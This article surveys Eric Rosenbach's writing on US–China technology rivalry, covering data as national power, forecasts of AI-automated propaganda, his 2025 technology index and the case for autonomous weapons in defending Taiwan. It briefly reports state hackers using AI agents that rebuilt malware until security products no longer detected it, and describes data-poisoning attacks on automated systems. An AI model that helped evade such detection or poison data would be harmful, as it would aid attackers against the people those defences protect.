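# Eric Rosenbach on US–China Technology Competition, AI and National Security

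## Rosenbach's career and his argument that data is a source of national power

Eric Rosenbach is an American former defence official who directs the Defense, Emerging Technology, and Strategy Program at the Belfer Center, the security-policy institute of the Harvard Kennedy School. He writes about the rivalry between the United States and China over technologies that armed forces want and civilian companies mostly build, especially artificial intelligence (AI). His publications, most of them co-authored, include policy essays, an index that scores 25 countries' technological strength, and a case for using autonomous weapons to defend Taiwan. Much of his other work builds on the argument in his early essays that data has become a source of national power and that Washington has no plan for it.

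### Career

Rosenbach started out as an Army intelligence officer. He commanded a telecommunications intelligence unit and, according to his Harvard Kennedy School faculty profile, led a team that worked with the National Security Agency to support commanders in Bosnia and Kosovo. From 2000 to 2002 he was chief security officer at Tiscali, a European internet provider. He advised Senator Chuck Hagel and, on the staff of the Senate Intelligence Committee, led oversight of counterterrorism programmes. At the Pentagon he was deputy assistant secretary for cyber policy (2011–2014), assistant secretary for global security and homeland defence (2014–2015) and then chief of staff to Secretary of Defense Ash Carter (2015–2017), by the Belfer Center's dates.

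Afterwards he and Carter ran the Belfer Center together. Rosenbach stayed on as co-director until June 2023, and now combines his programme with a senior lectureship. He has also sat on the Secretary of State's International Security Advisory Board and the Pentagon's Defense Business Board. It is unclear whether he still does, because the Belfer Center lists both seats as current and the Harvard Kennedy School lists them as past. The school also discloses that he sits on the board of Bounce Imaging, which makes throwable cameras for police and soldiers. This is relevant because he urges the government to work more closely with technology companies.

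When Carter took over the Pentagon in 2015, he faced a problem that Rosenbach has written about ever since. New technology now tends to reach civilian markets before the military, and many technology companies were wary of the government. Two years earlier Edward Snowden, an intelligence contractor, had leaked documents on how American agencies drew on those companies' data. Carter sought the companies' help. The Defense Innovation Unit, which opened that year, put Pentagon staff in technology hubs to look for commercial products the armed forces could use, including AI and big-data software. The Defense Digital Service brought software engineers from industry into the Pentagon for short tours to repair its systems. Harvard's two profiles of Rosenbach say that he led this effort and helped establish and manage both units. But Harvard is his employer, and neither profile makes clear which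 decisions were his and which were Carter's.

### *The Geopolitics of Information*

In May 2019, two years after leaving the Pentagon, Rosenbach published *The Geopolitics of Information* through the Belfer Center with Katherine Mansted, a researcher at the Australian National University's National Security College. They argue that states organized their infrastructure, trade and even social policy around manufacturing in the twentieth century, and should now organize them around information. In their view, authoritarian governments have understood this sooner than democracies.

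They break information power into four abilities: to influence other actors, to create wealth, to make better decisions than competitors, and to communicate quickly and securely. Technology has changed each of them. Social media lets a state reach foreign citizens directly. Companies built on data have displaced older firms as the most valuable on the stock market. Decision-making has changed because people could always collect more information than they could process, so they relied on small samples and gut feeling. The American census of 1880, for example, asked only 26 questions and took eight years to process. Machine learning, in which software improves by finding patterns in examples, reverses this because it generally works better with more data. They illustrate the fourth ability with a British admiral who burned French semaphore towers, but say little else about it.

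Rosenbach and Mansted argue that all information is now potentially strategic. In 1998 the political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye distinguished between free, commercial and strategic information, and only the strategic kind, such as state secrets, much concerned governments. Rosenbach and Mansted think these categories are no longer separate. Software that recognises friends in photographs can also pick out combatants, and software that steers a car can steer a tank. Logistics firms, hospitals, insurers and shops hold the datasets that train such software. Personal data can also be used against the people it describes. When Chinese hackers took the records of millions of people who had undergone American security checks, they got material for blackmail and recruitment. Data on the habits of people with no link to government is useful too. In 2016 Russian operatives aimed divisive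 posts at Facebook users who had "liked" pages about race.

The argument is solid on espionage but weaker on training data. Rosenbach and Mansted write that "a technical wunderkind is no longer needed" to produce a good learning algorithm, and that developers mostly need large amounts of good data. Yet they also recommend more visas for AI specialists, so they evidently still consider specialists necessary. They mention computing power only in passing, though Rosenbach's 2025 index scores it as a separate dimension of AI strength. They also never explain how a particular stolen dataset would lead to a particular military capability. Security-clearance files would help a spy choose a target, but it is much less obvious how they would help train a weapon.

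If data is this valuable, states will hoard it, which Rosenbach and Mansted call information mercantilism, after the early modern policy of building up national wealth at rivals' expense. In business, more data makes for better products, which attract more users, who produce more data, so a few companies end up dominant. Governments that apply this logic to countries try to acquire foreign data while keeping their own at home. China's 2016 cybersecurity law restricted foreign firms' access to data in the country, and Russia and India required companies to store certain data domestically. States can also benefit from data theft. The paper compares corporate data thieves to privateers, who enriched themselves while serving a crown. It suggests that China had a motive for the 2017 breach of Equifax, a credit-reporting firm, because Chinese finance lacked the well-organised consumer records that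 American firms had collected for decades.

Data is a poor fit for a zero-sum contest, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, because a copied database remains on its owner's servers, whereas oil that one country burns is gone. The exception is data whose value depends on exclusive possession, such as a trade secret. Rosenbach and Mansted partly accept this. They attribute the zero-sum view to Vladimir Putin, Narendra Modi and others, and warn democracies not to adopt it. Their account of why states hoard and steal data requires only that leaders hold this view, since a belief can shape policy even if it is false.

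To a reader in 2026, the paper's most original passage may be the one on corrupted data. Most state hacking up to then had stolen information or knocked systems offline. Rosenbach and Mansted expected a sharp rise in attacks on the integrity of data, because lenders, courts, markets and militaries were delegating parts of their decisions to software that depends on its input data. In what they call "food poisoning", an attacker alters the input so that the output goes wrong without anyone noticing. Their early example is Stuxnet, malware widely attributed to the United States and Israel, which made centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear plant malfunction while feeding normal-looking readings to the monitoring software. Even a failed attack can do damage, since suspicion of tampering may be enough to undermine confidence in a market or a government. This passage is the closest the paper comes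 to the technical AI safety concern that a system may fail in a way its operators cannot see, although here an enemy causes the failure.

The last part of the argument concerns governments that use the same tools on their own citizens. Rosenbach and Mansted call them information authoritarians, and their main example is China, for its censorship, AI-assisted surveillance and social credit system. They argue that a regime whose legitimacy rests on controlling information will treat that control as a core interest, on a par with its physical security, and so may see an American newspaper or charity as an attack. They also expect its leaders to face less public debate that might restrain them, and democracies to trust those leaders less even if they behave no worse. Weaker governments may copy the model. They "firmly believe" that democracy will adapt better in the long run, but say little more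 about why.

In a footnote, Rosenbach and Mansted limit their paper to narrow AI, meaning systems built to solve one kind of problem using one kind of data. They judge that AI able to do any intellectual task a human can do is unlikely in their lifetimes, so the paper does not consider an AI that escapes its makers' control. This focus is now dated, because the propagandists and hackers of 2026 use general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude.

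### The programme, and the risk that it turns Orwellian

In the Belfer Center paper, Rosenbach and Mansted make recommendations that rarely appear together in American politics. They want a national data protection law, stronger encryption, perhaps new antitrust legislation, faster construction of 5G networks, more visas for skilled workers, limits on foreign ownership of data-rich firms, and cyber operations against the networks that hostile states use. These proposals share the view that privacy is a security matter. If a foreign intelligence service can use consumer records to train AI or target propaganda, then a company that collects too much data and protects it poorly is a national weakness. Monopoly is also a weakness because it creates a single point of failure. In 2016, they write, one company's business decisions were the only barrier between Russian disinformation and the American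 public.

Later in 2019 the two condensed this into an article for *Foreign Affairs*, which Majalla reprinted as *How to Win the Battle Over Data*. They criticise American cyber strategy for habitually protecting routers, servers and laptops while neglecting the information on them. An American company might have to deal with more than 50 overlapping data laws that still failed to guarantee basic protection, so they argue that Congress should replace these laws with a national regime. They also argue that Congress should fund AI companies whose work has no immediate market, that intelligence agencies should share threat assessments with technology firms and social media platforms, and that the government should publicise evidence of Chinese and Russian bribery, election interference and use of cyber-mercenaries.

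Much of this depends on companies that Rosenbach has little trust in. The article describes an American private sector that "rarely acts in the American national interest". The year before, in *Can Democracy Survive in the Information Age?*, Rosenbach and Mansted (2018) complained of "a post-Snowden reluctance to cooperate with government" in Silicon Valley and asked Congress to make platforms label foreign bots and disclose who pays for political advertisements. The cooperation they have in mind is only partly voluntary, because companies could choose whether to sell to the Pentagon but would have to protect their users' data and label bots.

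In their Belfer Center paper, Rosenbach and Mansted contrast the United States with China, where they say Xi Jinping's doctrine of civil-military fusion means that any technology in private or academic hands "must be shared with the Chinese military". The Pentagon, by contrast, had to "rebuild bridges", and they present the Defense Innovation Unit as a model for doing so without mentioning that Rosenbach had helped to run it. Their only source for the claim that sharing is compulsory is a Bloomberg article by two American commentators. A few months later the wording in *Foreign Affairs* was milder, saying that the doctrine "yokes together" the research of companies, the arms industry and military intelligence. If sharing is compulsory, every Chinese laboratory is in effect a military one, and cutting ties with all of them looks prudent. But if the state works through contracts and incentives,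 as Washington also does, the two countries differ only in degree. Later evidence seems closer to the milder version, at least on propaganda. The German Marshall Fund's *Outsourcing Influence* (2026) describes for-profit firms that help the Communist Party to shape opinion abroad.

Rosenbach and Mansted concede in the Majalla text that such a programme could come across as Orwellian, or actually turn out that way, "without the right political leadership". A government that shares intelligence with social media platforms, funds "genuine narratives" and defends the "information environment" has most of what it needs to manage what its own citizens read. Relying on "the right political leadership" is a weak answer, since the worry is what happens under the wrong leadership. The programme does contain better safeguards. Encryption and data protection limit what a state can see as well as what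 a thief can, and in the 2019 paper they call for coordination between agencies instead of centralised control. But neither text proposes a court, inspector or independent body to rule on when the defence of the information environment has become control of it.

Rosenbach and Mansted give less attention to a second problem, a security dilemma in which a measure that one side regards as defensive gives the other a reason to arm. They warn that China and Russia treat control of information at home as a vital interest and may escalate if they think it is under threat. Yet they also advise Washington to deter attacks by threatening that control. In 2018 they wanted any American response to "always include some aspect of an incisive information operation". By May 2019 they preferred disabling an adversary's computer systems to answering with propaganda. They still supported making the threat,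 but granted that thresholds and escalation in this kind of contest needed more study.

### The forecast of propaganda "on auto-pilot"

In a May 2019 Belfer Center paper, Rosenbach and Mansted predicted that within five years, advances in AI would let propagandists run mass influence campaigns "on auto-pilot", target the most susceptible people, improve the campaigns continuously from live feedback, and produce fake audio and video cheaply. The 2018 paper describes how such automation would work. An adversary would set the objective and then find it worthwhile to "take humans out of the loop at the tactical level", because software could write, test and adjust the messages, and each extra bot would cost almost nothing. The forecast is about what propagandists would be able to do, so it is easier to meet than a forecast of what they would actually do.

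The part about fakes has come true. According to FDD (2026), a hawkish Washington think tank, *The New York Times* identified more than 110 separate pro-Iranian deepfakes in two weeks during the war with Iran in March 2026. In 2018 Rosenbach and Mansted expected that, in the long run, certificates of authenticity for audio and video would catch up with the forgers, much as websites acquired security certificates, but forgers were still producing fakes quickly eight years later.

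The best evidence on targeting comes from internal documents of the Beijing company GoLaxy that researchers at Vanderbilt University made public in August 2025. The researchers included Brett Goldstein, a former head of the Defense Digital Service (GovCon Exec, 2025). The documents describe propaganda that AI tailors to individual readers, apparently already in use in Hong Kong and Taiwan. Goldstein's colleague Brett Benson had thought that cost, scale and labour limited such work, but concluded that "those limits no longer apply" (Vanderbilt University, *AI propaganda has arrived*, 2025). The files also listed dossiers on 2,000 American public figures, including at least 117 Republican members of Congress (The Record). Rosenbach and Mansted had described very similar uses for personal data. However, the dossiers are evidence of preparation, not of a campaign, and the company may have exaggerated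 its product in its own documents. GoLaxy grew out of a state-run research institute, but Defense One (2025) found no public confirmation that the government directly controls it.

The autopilot is harder to judge. Six weeks after the five years ran out, the Justice Department (2024) announced a search of 968 social media accounts that Russian actors had used for an "AI-enhanced" bot farm. Two years later, an Iranian network posed as Americans and gathered nearly 80,000 followers before Meta took it down. Its operators used AI to generate the posts and manage the fake accounts, according to OECD's *Meta Dismantles Iranian AI-Driven Influence Network Targeting US Citizens* (2026), a machine-written summary in an incident database. In September 2026, Anthropic, the company behind Claude, described nine influence operations, some of which used hundreds of fake accounts to push one political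 view for a week, according to WDBO.

The daily work of such operations still involves many people, though. The operators of the accounts in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), which were probably run from China, asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions across several platforms. They also asked it to polish their work reports, which suggests they answered to a manager. OpenAI found a similar user with ties to Chinese law enforcement and judged the wider effort "large-scale, resource-intensive and sustained", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). A fully automated campaign should not need so many resources. In Latin America, Russian operatives set up a fake research centre and hired local staff who did not know whom they were working for. Those employees, rather than a model, seem to have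 written much of what the centre published, according to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026).

These cases are a biased sample because AI companies can describe only the operations that used their own models and got caught. A propagandist running a freely downloadable model on private machines would not appear among them, so the cases cannot rule out a fully automatic campaign elsewhere. They do show that in 2026 several state-linked operators with access to capable AI were still using it as an assistant.

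Automation has gone further in hacking. In the case studies in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, AI carried out or directed most of the intrusions, while people chose the targets and reviewed the results. One Russian espionage group used agents that checked whether security products detected its malware and rebuilt it until none did. Rosenbach and Mansted had described propaganda working this way, with live feedback and no humans in the loop at the tactical level.

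Two Six Technologies, a contractor that trains software to find inauthentic accounts on X, found that Russian and Chinese operators halved their number of posts between 2024 and 2026 while the content got better, even though automation had cut the cost of posting to near zero. Each country kept between 5,000 and 11,000 such accounts active, according to Cyber Security News. The company's *More Sophistication, Less Slop* explains that operators were reusing old accounts and making them behave more like people, in part to get past the platforms' own AI. The firm works in detection, so it has some interest in portraying its adversaries as sophisticated, but the finding agrees with another prediction from 2018, that fake personas would become harder to detect.

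The forecast also assumed that the propagandists would be authoritarian. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, traced a network of more than 50 fake profiles on X that used AI to urge Iranians to revolt. Some of the network's activity coincided with Israel's military campaign of June 2025, and the group thinks Israel probably ran it, according to Schneier (2025) in *AI-Enabled Influence Operation Against Iran*. The network attacked a closed regime's control over its own information, which Rosenbach and Mansted had described as a weak point that democracies should threaten.

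The 2019 paper assumes that social media is "the key to public opinion", and much of its warning about personal data depends on that assumption. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that AI can raise the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns but treats their effect on public opinion as an open question.

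## How the 2025 index compares American and Chinese strength in AI

In 2019 Rosenbach argued that data had become a source of national power, but he offered no way to measure which country had more of it. The *Critical and Emerging Technologies Index* (Rosenbach, Baltussen and colleagues, 2025), from his programme at Harvard, scores 25 countries in AI, biotechnology, semiconductors, space and quantum technology. It also scores seven of those countries, including Britain and Turkey, as a European bloc. The United States comes first in all five sectors, and China comes second overall. Europe's total is roughly half of the American total and two-thirds of the Chinese total, so China's is about three-quarters of the American total.

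The ranking depends on many choices about what to count and how much weight to give it. Rosenbach and colleagues are open about this and published an online dashboard with sliders that let readers set their own weights.

### How raw figures become a score

The Index divides the five sectors into 48 pillars, such as human capital or computing power, and fills them with more than 3,375 data points, mostly from 2023. Dollars, patents and supercomputers have no common unit, so every measure goes through the same normalisation:

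score = (country's figure − lowest figure) ÷ (highest figure − lowest figure)

The leading country gets 1 and the last gets 0. In an example from the annex, the best country averages about 2,374 high-quality publications across five fields of biotechnology and the worst has none, so a country with 150 scores 0.063. Each sector score, out of 100, is the weighted sum of its pillar scores. The composite is a weighted average of the five sector scores.

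These scores are relative, so a country that improves can still lose points if the leader improves faster. Where a country published no figure, Rosenbach and colleagues estimated one from variables such as GDP and population. Part of a secretive state's score may therefore reflect the size of its economy.

The 2025 index bases its sector weights on scores from one to five on six criteria. Geopolitical significance counts for 30% of a sector's total, leverage over other sectors for 25% and contribution to GDP for 15%. Dual-use potential (military as well as civilian value), supply-chain risk and time to maturity count for 10% each. Semiconductors scored five on every criterion, for a total of 5.00. AI scored four on most criteria but three for GDP and two for maturity, for a total of 3.65. Biotechnology totaled 3.20, space 2.30 and quantum 1.00. Dividing each total by their sum, 15.15, gives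 semiconductors 33.0% and AI 24.1%. Rounding brings AI to a weight of 25% and semiconductors to 35%. Biotechnology gets 20%, space 15% and quantum the remaining 5%.

Those scores are judgements, and the score of two for maturity looks low for a technology already in wide use. But the weights are not very sensitive to them. Even if AI had scored five on every criterion, its weight would have risen only to about 30%.

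The table shows how different weights affect a composite score. Country A is a hypothetical case from the annex, and the figures for Country B are invented for comparison.

| | AI | Biotech | Semiconductors | Space | Quantum | Index weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 3.75 | 5.00 | 8.20 | 4.50 | 3.70 | 5.67 | 5.03 |
| Country B | 9.00 | 5.00 | 4.00 | 4.50 | 3.70 | 5.51 | 5.24 |

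Under the Index's weights, Country A scores 5.67 (0.25 × 3.75 + 0.20 × 5.00 + 0.35 × 8.20 + 0.15 × 4.50 + 0.05 × 3.70) and beats Country B because chips count for more than AI. If every sector counted for 20%, Country B would win.

No choice of sector weights can put China ahead of the United States overall, because the United States leads in all five sectors. But Rosenbach and colleagues note that small adjustments to the pillar weights within biotechnology, where the two countries are closest, put China ahead in that sector.

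### The eight AI pillars

Few of the things that make a country strong in AI can be counted directly, so each pillar uses a stand-in.

| Pillar | Weight | What the Index counts |
|---|---|---|
| Economic resources | 20% | Private funding for AI |
| Human capital | 20% | AI publications |
| Algorithms | 15% | Notable machine-learning models |
| Computing power | 15% | Supercomputers in the TOP500 ranking |
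| Data | 15% | Internet users and broadband subscriptions per head |
| Accuracy of top models | 10% | How often a country's best models beat others in tests |
| Global player | 2.5% | Part in AI summits, safety guidelines and international initiatives |
| Regulatory | 2.5% | AI-related bills that became law from 2016 to 2023 |

The United States leads in money, algorithms, computing power and accurate models, and China leads in data and human capital. The leader in each pillar gets all of its points, so the United States gets 60 points and China 35 from the pillars they lead. Overall, China scores far below the United States and only slightly above Europe. Europe has much less money than China but comes close to its score because the two do about equally well in computing power and algorithms.

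Rosenbach and colleagues used a special rule for China in the funding pillar because state-guided funds there mix public and private money. They added $2.16 billion from these funds to the Chinese venture capital figure for 2023. They report that several other sources, using different methods, also show a sizeable American lead in funding.

Rosenbach and colleagues score security in biotechnology and quantum technology but not in AI, which is odd for a project led by a former Pentagon chief of staff. AI safety counts only in the "global player" pillar, which rewards countries for signing up to safety guidelines. A government that ignored AI safety completely would lose at most 2.5 points out of 100.

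### Data and talent, where China leads

The Index ranks China first in data but well behind the United States in AI overall. China should be ahead if data were as decisive as Rosenbach and Mansted suggested in 2019. The Index gives data a weight of 15%, no more than computing power and less than human capital, both of which mattered less in the 2019 paper. Rosenbach's position had clearly changed, since the Index describes data as one of three things that "largely determine competitive advantage", alongside computing power and skilled people.

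The result is still a poor test of the older claim, because the Index counts people online, not the datasets that developers train on. A billion internet users may produce a great deal of data, but the count does not show who can use it or whether it is any good. Rosenbach and Giannone write in *US, China and Europe*, an article on the Index for the Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore, that China generates huge amounts of raw data, while the United States compensates with industrial and military datasets "of the highest quality". If quality matters that much, China's lead in this pillar may give it little advantage.

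China's lead in human capital rests on publications, which Rosenbach and colleagues call an imperfect proxy. Papers vary in quality, and AI breakthroughs increasingly come from companies instead of universities. Reliance on publications also explains why another well-known ranking seems to contradict theirs. In December 2025 the Australian Strategic Policy Institute put China ahead in 66 of 74 technologies and the United States ahead in the other eight. According to The Strategist's *ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker* (2025), the institute's own account of the update, the tracker measures research performance, not a country's overall strength. It compares countries' shares of the 10% most-cited papers from 2020 to 2024.

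By that measure China leads even in generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, although American companies build the strongest models. A company can build a leading model without publishing much about it. The tracker leaves out money, chips and finished products, where the Index finds the American advantage. It uses highly cited research as an early sign of future capability, so it may be a better guide to the 2030s than to today. It also does not independently confirm China's lead in human capital, because Rosenbach and colleagues took some of their publication data from an earlier version of the tracker.

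The update also found, however, that the United States employed the largest share of the people who wrote the most cited papers, with China and the European Union close together in second place. These figures cover all 74 technologies, so they may not hold for AI alone. If they did, and if the Index counted top researchers by where they work instead of counting papers, the United States would gain the 20 points for human capital and have 80 points for first places against China's 15. The choice of proxy can matter more than any of the weights a user can adjust on the dashboard.

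### French models, DeepSeek and old data

In the pillar for accurate models, Rosenbach and colleagues put the United States far ahead, followed, surprisingly, by France and then China. The figures come from a Stanford benchmark, launched in December 2023, which records how often each model beats the others across a range of tests. The Belfer Center's *Critical and Emerging Technologies Index 2025* (2025), a companion report on France, describes the country as relying mainly on the start-up Mistral in generative AI and as short of computing power. France ranks sixth in AI overall, so its second place for accuracy probably means that Mistral's models did well on a particular leaderboard, not that France was better than China at making accurate models.

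That picture was already out of date when the Index appeared. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released its R1 model in January 2025, and Alibaba had released its Qwen3 models that spring. Rosenbach and colleagues credit DeepSeek with cutting development costs through leaner designs and more efficient training. They conclude that the American lead "may be more vulnerable than previously assumed".

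This is a reasonable reading, since the United States leads in the most expensive inputs and cheap training makes those matter less. However, American companies can also copy efficient methods and run them on many more chips. A larger problem is that the two models support the commentary but do not affect the scores, which rest mostly on data from 2023. Rosenbach and colleagues acknowledge that the Index does not account for short-term developments. It is also a first edition, so it cannot show a trend, and their statement that China is "closing the gap" draws on other evidence.

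Every AI bill that becomes law raises a country's score on the regulation pillar, whether the law helps developers or hinders them. Yet Rosenbach and colleagues blame European data protection rules for making it harder to train large models. The pillar's low weight may therefore be an advantage, since counting laws this way could have badly distorted the results at a weight of 20%.

### What they want Washington to do

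No country controls the whole supply chain for advanced chips. The United States depends on partners for parts of it, so Rosenbach and colleagues recommend closer cooperation with Europe, Japan and South Korea. Their argument is strongest for semiconductors, where the United States could not quickly replace suppliers in Japan, Taiwan and South Korea.

Rosenbach and his colleagues also argue that Washington should stop cutting academic research, "reverse volatile actions on trade" and end its clashes with universities. Harvard was in the middle of such a clash when the Index appeared, so they had an interest in the outcome. Their advice is plausible if America leads because of its research and talent, as they believe, but figures from 2023 cannot measure the effects of cuts made in 2025.

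The most specific advice concerns export controls. American rules restricted the sale of advanced chips to China, but a company that could not buy a chip might still be able to rent time on one through a cloud service abroad. Rosenbach and colleagues warned that controls would "likely fall short" unless governments dealt with this, and they wanted detailed intelligence on cloud computing for AI and substantial penalties for breaking the rules. A Biden-era regulation, the Framework for AI Diffusion, had tried to address the problem, but the Trump administration was preparing to replace it.

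Cloud computing is hard for the Index to measure, for the same reason it is hard for governments. Rosenbach and colleagues point to the United Arab Emirates, which looks weak in AI investment but controls substantial computing power through the company G42. They also concede that a list of supercomputers omits much of the capacity that matters for AI. The count gives equal weight to every machine on the list, from the largest to the smallest.

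### Chips and the race since the Index

Better evidence published since then supports the American lead in computing power. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that the Chinese company Huawei would produce only 1% to 2% as much advanced AI computing capacity in 2026 as the United States. This estimate counts newly made chips but not the foreign ones that Chinese companies buy or rent, so the gap in what they can use is probably smaller. Still, leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have said publicly that limited access to advanced chips is the main constraint on their AI plans.

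Rosenbach and Giannone had described the world's dependence on the American chip designer Nvidia and on TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures the most advanced chips, as "almost absolute". They think the controls Washington imposed in 2022 exposed how much China relied on foreign machinery and design software. They say Beijing responded with billions in public investment to build a domestic industry. Controls that slow China now may also push it towards independence in the long run, and the article does not weigh the two effects.

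According to CSIS's *Export Controls*, the Trump administration relaxed the rules on Nvidia's H200 chip in December 2025 and began approving sales to China case by case. Some analysts feared that Chinese orders would take up manufacturing capacity that American customers needed. Licensing chip shipments does not restrict computing power rented abroad, the gap that Rosenbach and colleagues had identified.

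The United States has a large advantage in chips, but Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, put its lead in the most advanced AI at about six months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). He added that the effort to stay ahead should not come at the expense of AI safety. His estimate is compatible with the Index, which mostly measures the inputs to AI, because he was judging the results. A country with far fewer chips can stay fairly close if it uses them well and learns from the leader's work.

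Others doubt that there is a single AI race. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, his testimony to a House committee, Chan (2026) described American data centres with hundreds of thousands of AI chips, and said that the United States would have a decisive advantage if computing power and the race to build human-level AI were all that mattered. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) puts the United States ahead in software and commercial AI tools, and China ahead in physical AI, which controls robots and other machines. No pillar in the Index's AI sector measures physical AI, although China's ability to mass-produce drones would matter a great deal in a war.

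Rosenbach and Giannone rank AI as a geopolitical asset "on par with nuclear deterrence", but they do not develop the comparison. Nuclear deterrence works because each side can threaten to destroy the other, and the Index measures no such ability. Their more useful claim is that the country that builds AI into its state and economy will win the AI race, not the one with the most patents. The Index cites the political scientist Jeffrey Ding for a similar view, that long-term growth depends more on imitation than on invention. Yet none of its eight AI pillars measures how widely companies, public services or armed forces use AI, even though Rosenbach expects this to decide the race.

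## The case for autonomous weapons in the defence of Taiwan

Early in 2025, a few months before the Index appeared, the Belfer Center published *The Autonomous Arsenal in Defense of Taiwan*, in which Rosenbach, Ethan Lee and Bethany Russell argue that the United States needs fully autonomous weapons to help defend Taiwan against China. They mean weapons that can carry out a mission without human intervention once activated. They also think that suitable ones are at least five years away, and that Washington would probably not use them against a blockade, which they consider China's most likely strategy.

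### The argument from jamming

Modern forces depend on satellites, radio links and GPS to find and hit targets. The doctrine of China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), calls for attacking these systems. A remotely piloted drone that loses its link no longer receives instructions, and without GPS it may not be able to navigate. Rosenbach, Lee and Russell conclude that the United States needs weapons that can navigate, find targets and attack on their own.

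They also want more weapons. In wargames they cite, American forces lose dozens of ships and run out of long-range munitions within the first week. Replacing those munitions is slow and expensive. One important anti-ship missile costs $3 million, takes two years to produce and fits only two types of American aircraft. Attritable weapons, which are cheap enough to lose, could make up part of the shortage. They would also force Chinese commanders to spread their defences over many more targets.

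The war in Ukraine partly supports this case. Rosenbach, Lee and Russell report that drones there had become less effective since late summer 2024, as both sides got better at jamming and at faking GPS signals. They take this as a reason to develop full autonomy faster. But Ukrainian units were also steering drones by cable, which keeps a person in control and is immune to radio jamming. A cable is no use to a drone that has to cross the Taiwan Strait, but it might be enough for a soldier defending a beach. Jamming is therefore a much stronger argument for autonomy in long-range weapons than in short-range ones.

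### A blockade and an invasion

One of the analysis's two main assumptions is that the PLA wants to be able to invade Taiwan by 2027, as American officials often say. Rosenbach, Lee and Russell use the year as a benchmark for preparation and think a blockade or invasion is more likely after it. But their own timetable runs for five years from early 2025, so it ends in 2030, three years after the benchmark. Any autonomous weapons that helped in 2027 would have to be simpler than the ones they call for.

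The other assumption is that American intelligence would give enough warning and show whether a blockade or an invasion was coming. Without that intelligence, the Pentagon might not get its weapons to the region in time. Rosenbach, Lee and Russell themselves give a reason to doubt this assumption. Washington would have less time to notice a blockade turning into an invasion, because Chinese warships would already be at sea around Taiwan.

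In Rosenbach, Lee and Russell's blockade scenario, Beijing announces stricter customs inspections and sends its coast guard to stop merchant ships near Taiwan's main ports. The Chinese navy stays nearby to deter interference. Beijing can adjust the pressure by boarding every ship or only a few, and by holding them for hours or days. The United States could respond with surveillance, escorts for merchant ships or a blockade of its own. The three see no clear advantage for fully autonomous weapons in any of these tasks. Leaders who wanted China to back down would also want to decide for themselves when it had crossed a red line.

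An autonomous weapon with orders to fire on any Chinese vessel that entered Taiwanese waters might still serve as a tripwire, since nobody in Washington would have to decide to fire under pressure. But American leaders would find it hard to prove they had given such orders, and Chinese forces might test them in small steps. Rosenbach, Lee and Russell expect commanders to rely instead on semi-autonomous systems, which engage only targets or groups of targets that a human has selected. These could collect intelligence, escort tanker aircraft or lay advanced mines.

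An invasion would make restraint harder. In this scenario China begins with cyberattacks and jamming, then fires missiles that can reach Taiwan in eight minutes. Warships protect the landing force, and civilian ferries built to military requirements help carry it. American aircraft carriers have to stay far from the Chinese coast, because a large enough missile barrage would overwhelm their defences. Commanders could send cheap uncrewed weapons much closer and in larger numbers.

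Yet Rosenbach, Lee and Russell think autonomous weapons are unlikely to decide the war, or to change the military balance between the United States and China in the near term. They point out that mass drone attacks by Russia on Ukraine and by Iran on Israel achieved little by themselves against strong air defences, and China's defences are also strong.

Their most detailed combat example is a smaller fight over Kinmen, a Taiwanese-held island less than four kilometres from China at its nearest point. The United States and Taiwan send in two types of small drone, the Altius-600 and the C-100, where neither a crewed Apache helicopter nor a large uncrewed MQ-9B would survive. The drones jam Chinese radios, deliver medical supplies and attack troops. Many of them would be lost too, but commanders can accept those losses, which is the main reason the drones are useful. Kinmen would still almost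 certainly fall if China sent enough troops, but China would lose more in taking it.

In the example, Taiwanese commanders order the strikes, which requires a working link to the drones, so the example does not test the case for full autonomy. It also mistakenly has the C-100 dropping 13-kilogram explosives, when the C-100 can carry only up to five kilograms.

Scenarios like these help identify what a plan depends on. For example, remote control fails if jamming works, and weapons stored far away are no help if warning comes late. But a scenario cannot show how likely a war is or how many weapons would be enough to stop an invasion. Rosenbach, Lee and Russell did not simulate the same battle with and without autonomous weapons, and they do not estimate how many of the weapons would get through Chinese defences. They call these weapons "necessary" in their summary but later describe them as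 "one promising option", which is closer to what their analysis supports.

### Levels of autonomy and the five-year estimate

The Pentagon counts a weapon as autonomous if it can select and engage targets without further human input, even if an operator can override it. Rosenbach, Lee and Russell add their own five-level scale, based on expert interviews and existing scales, including one for self-driving cars. They give a rating of two or three at most to the AI-assisted drones in Ukraine and to the Switchblade, a small attack drone that operators program with a target before launch.

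At level five, people decide when and how to deploy the weapon, which then needs no guidance. It must also follow how a battle develops, choose what new information to collect, and infer intent from how people and vehicles behave. Rosenbach, Lee and Russell think a war over Taiwan would require level four or five.

This is far more than a weapon needs to work without a human link. A naval mine that explodes when it detects a ship has no such link, and they mention mines and homing torpedoes as early forms of autonomy. Jamming is a good reason to want weapons that can work without one. It is less clear why the weapons would also need to understand intentions, unless they were meant to choose carefully among many possible targets.

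Rosenbach, Lee and Russell base their five-year estimate on a judgement about several unsolved problems rather than calculating it from a development schedule. One problem is that developers need labelled images, radar scans and sound recordings of Chinese forces, but PLA exercises do not supply enough to prepare a weapon for a large war. Developers would have to add artificial data, for example from a generative adversarial network. In such a network, one model produces fake data, another tries to tell it from real data, and both improve as they compete. Any flaws in the fake data could then cause much larger errors in the weapon. Developers also need security clearances to handle classified data and the models trained on it, which slows the work further.

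Computing is another problem. A weapon that cannot reach a distant data centre has to carry its own computer, and more accurate models tend to need more time and power. To show how tight the limits are, Rosenbach, Lee and Russell describe a hypothetical 20-kilogram drone with six rotors and a 6-kilogram lithium-ion battery:

- Energy: 6 kg × 250 watt-hours per kg = 1,500 watt-hours
- Flight time: 1,500 watt-hours ÷ 3,000 watts = 0.5 hours, or 30 minutes
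- Distance: 0.5 hours × 50 km/h = 25 km

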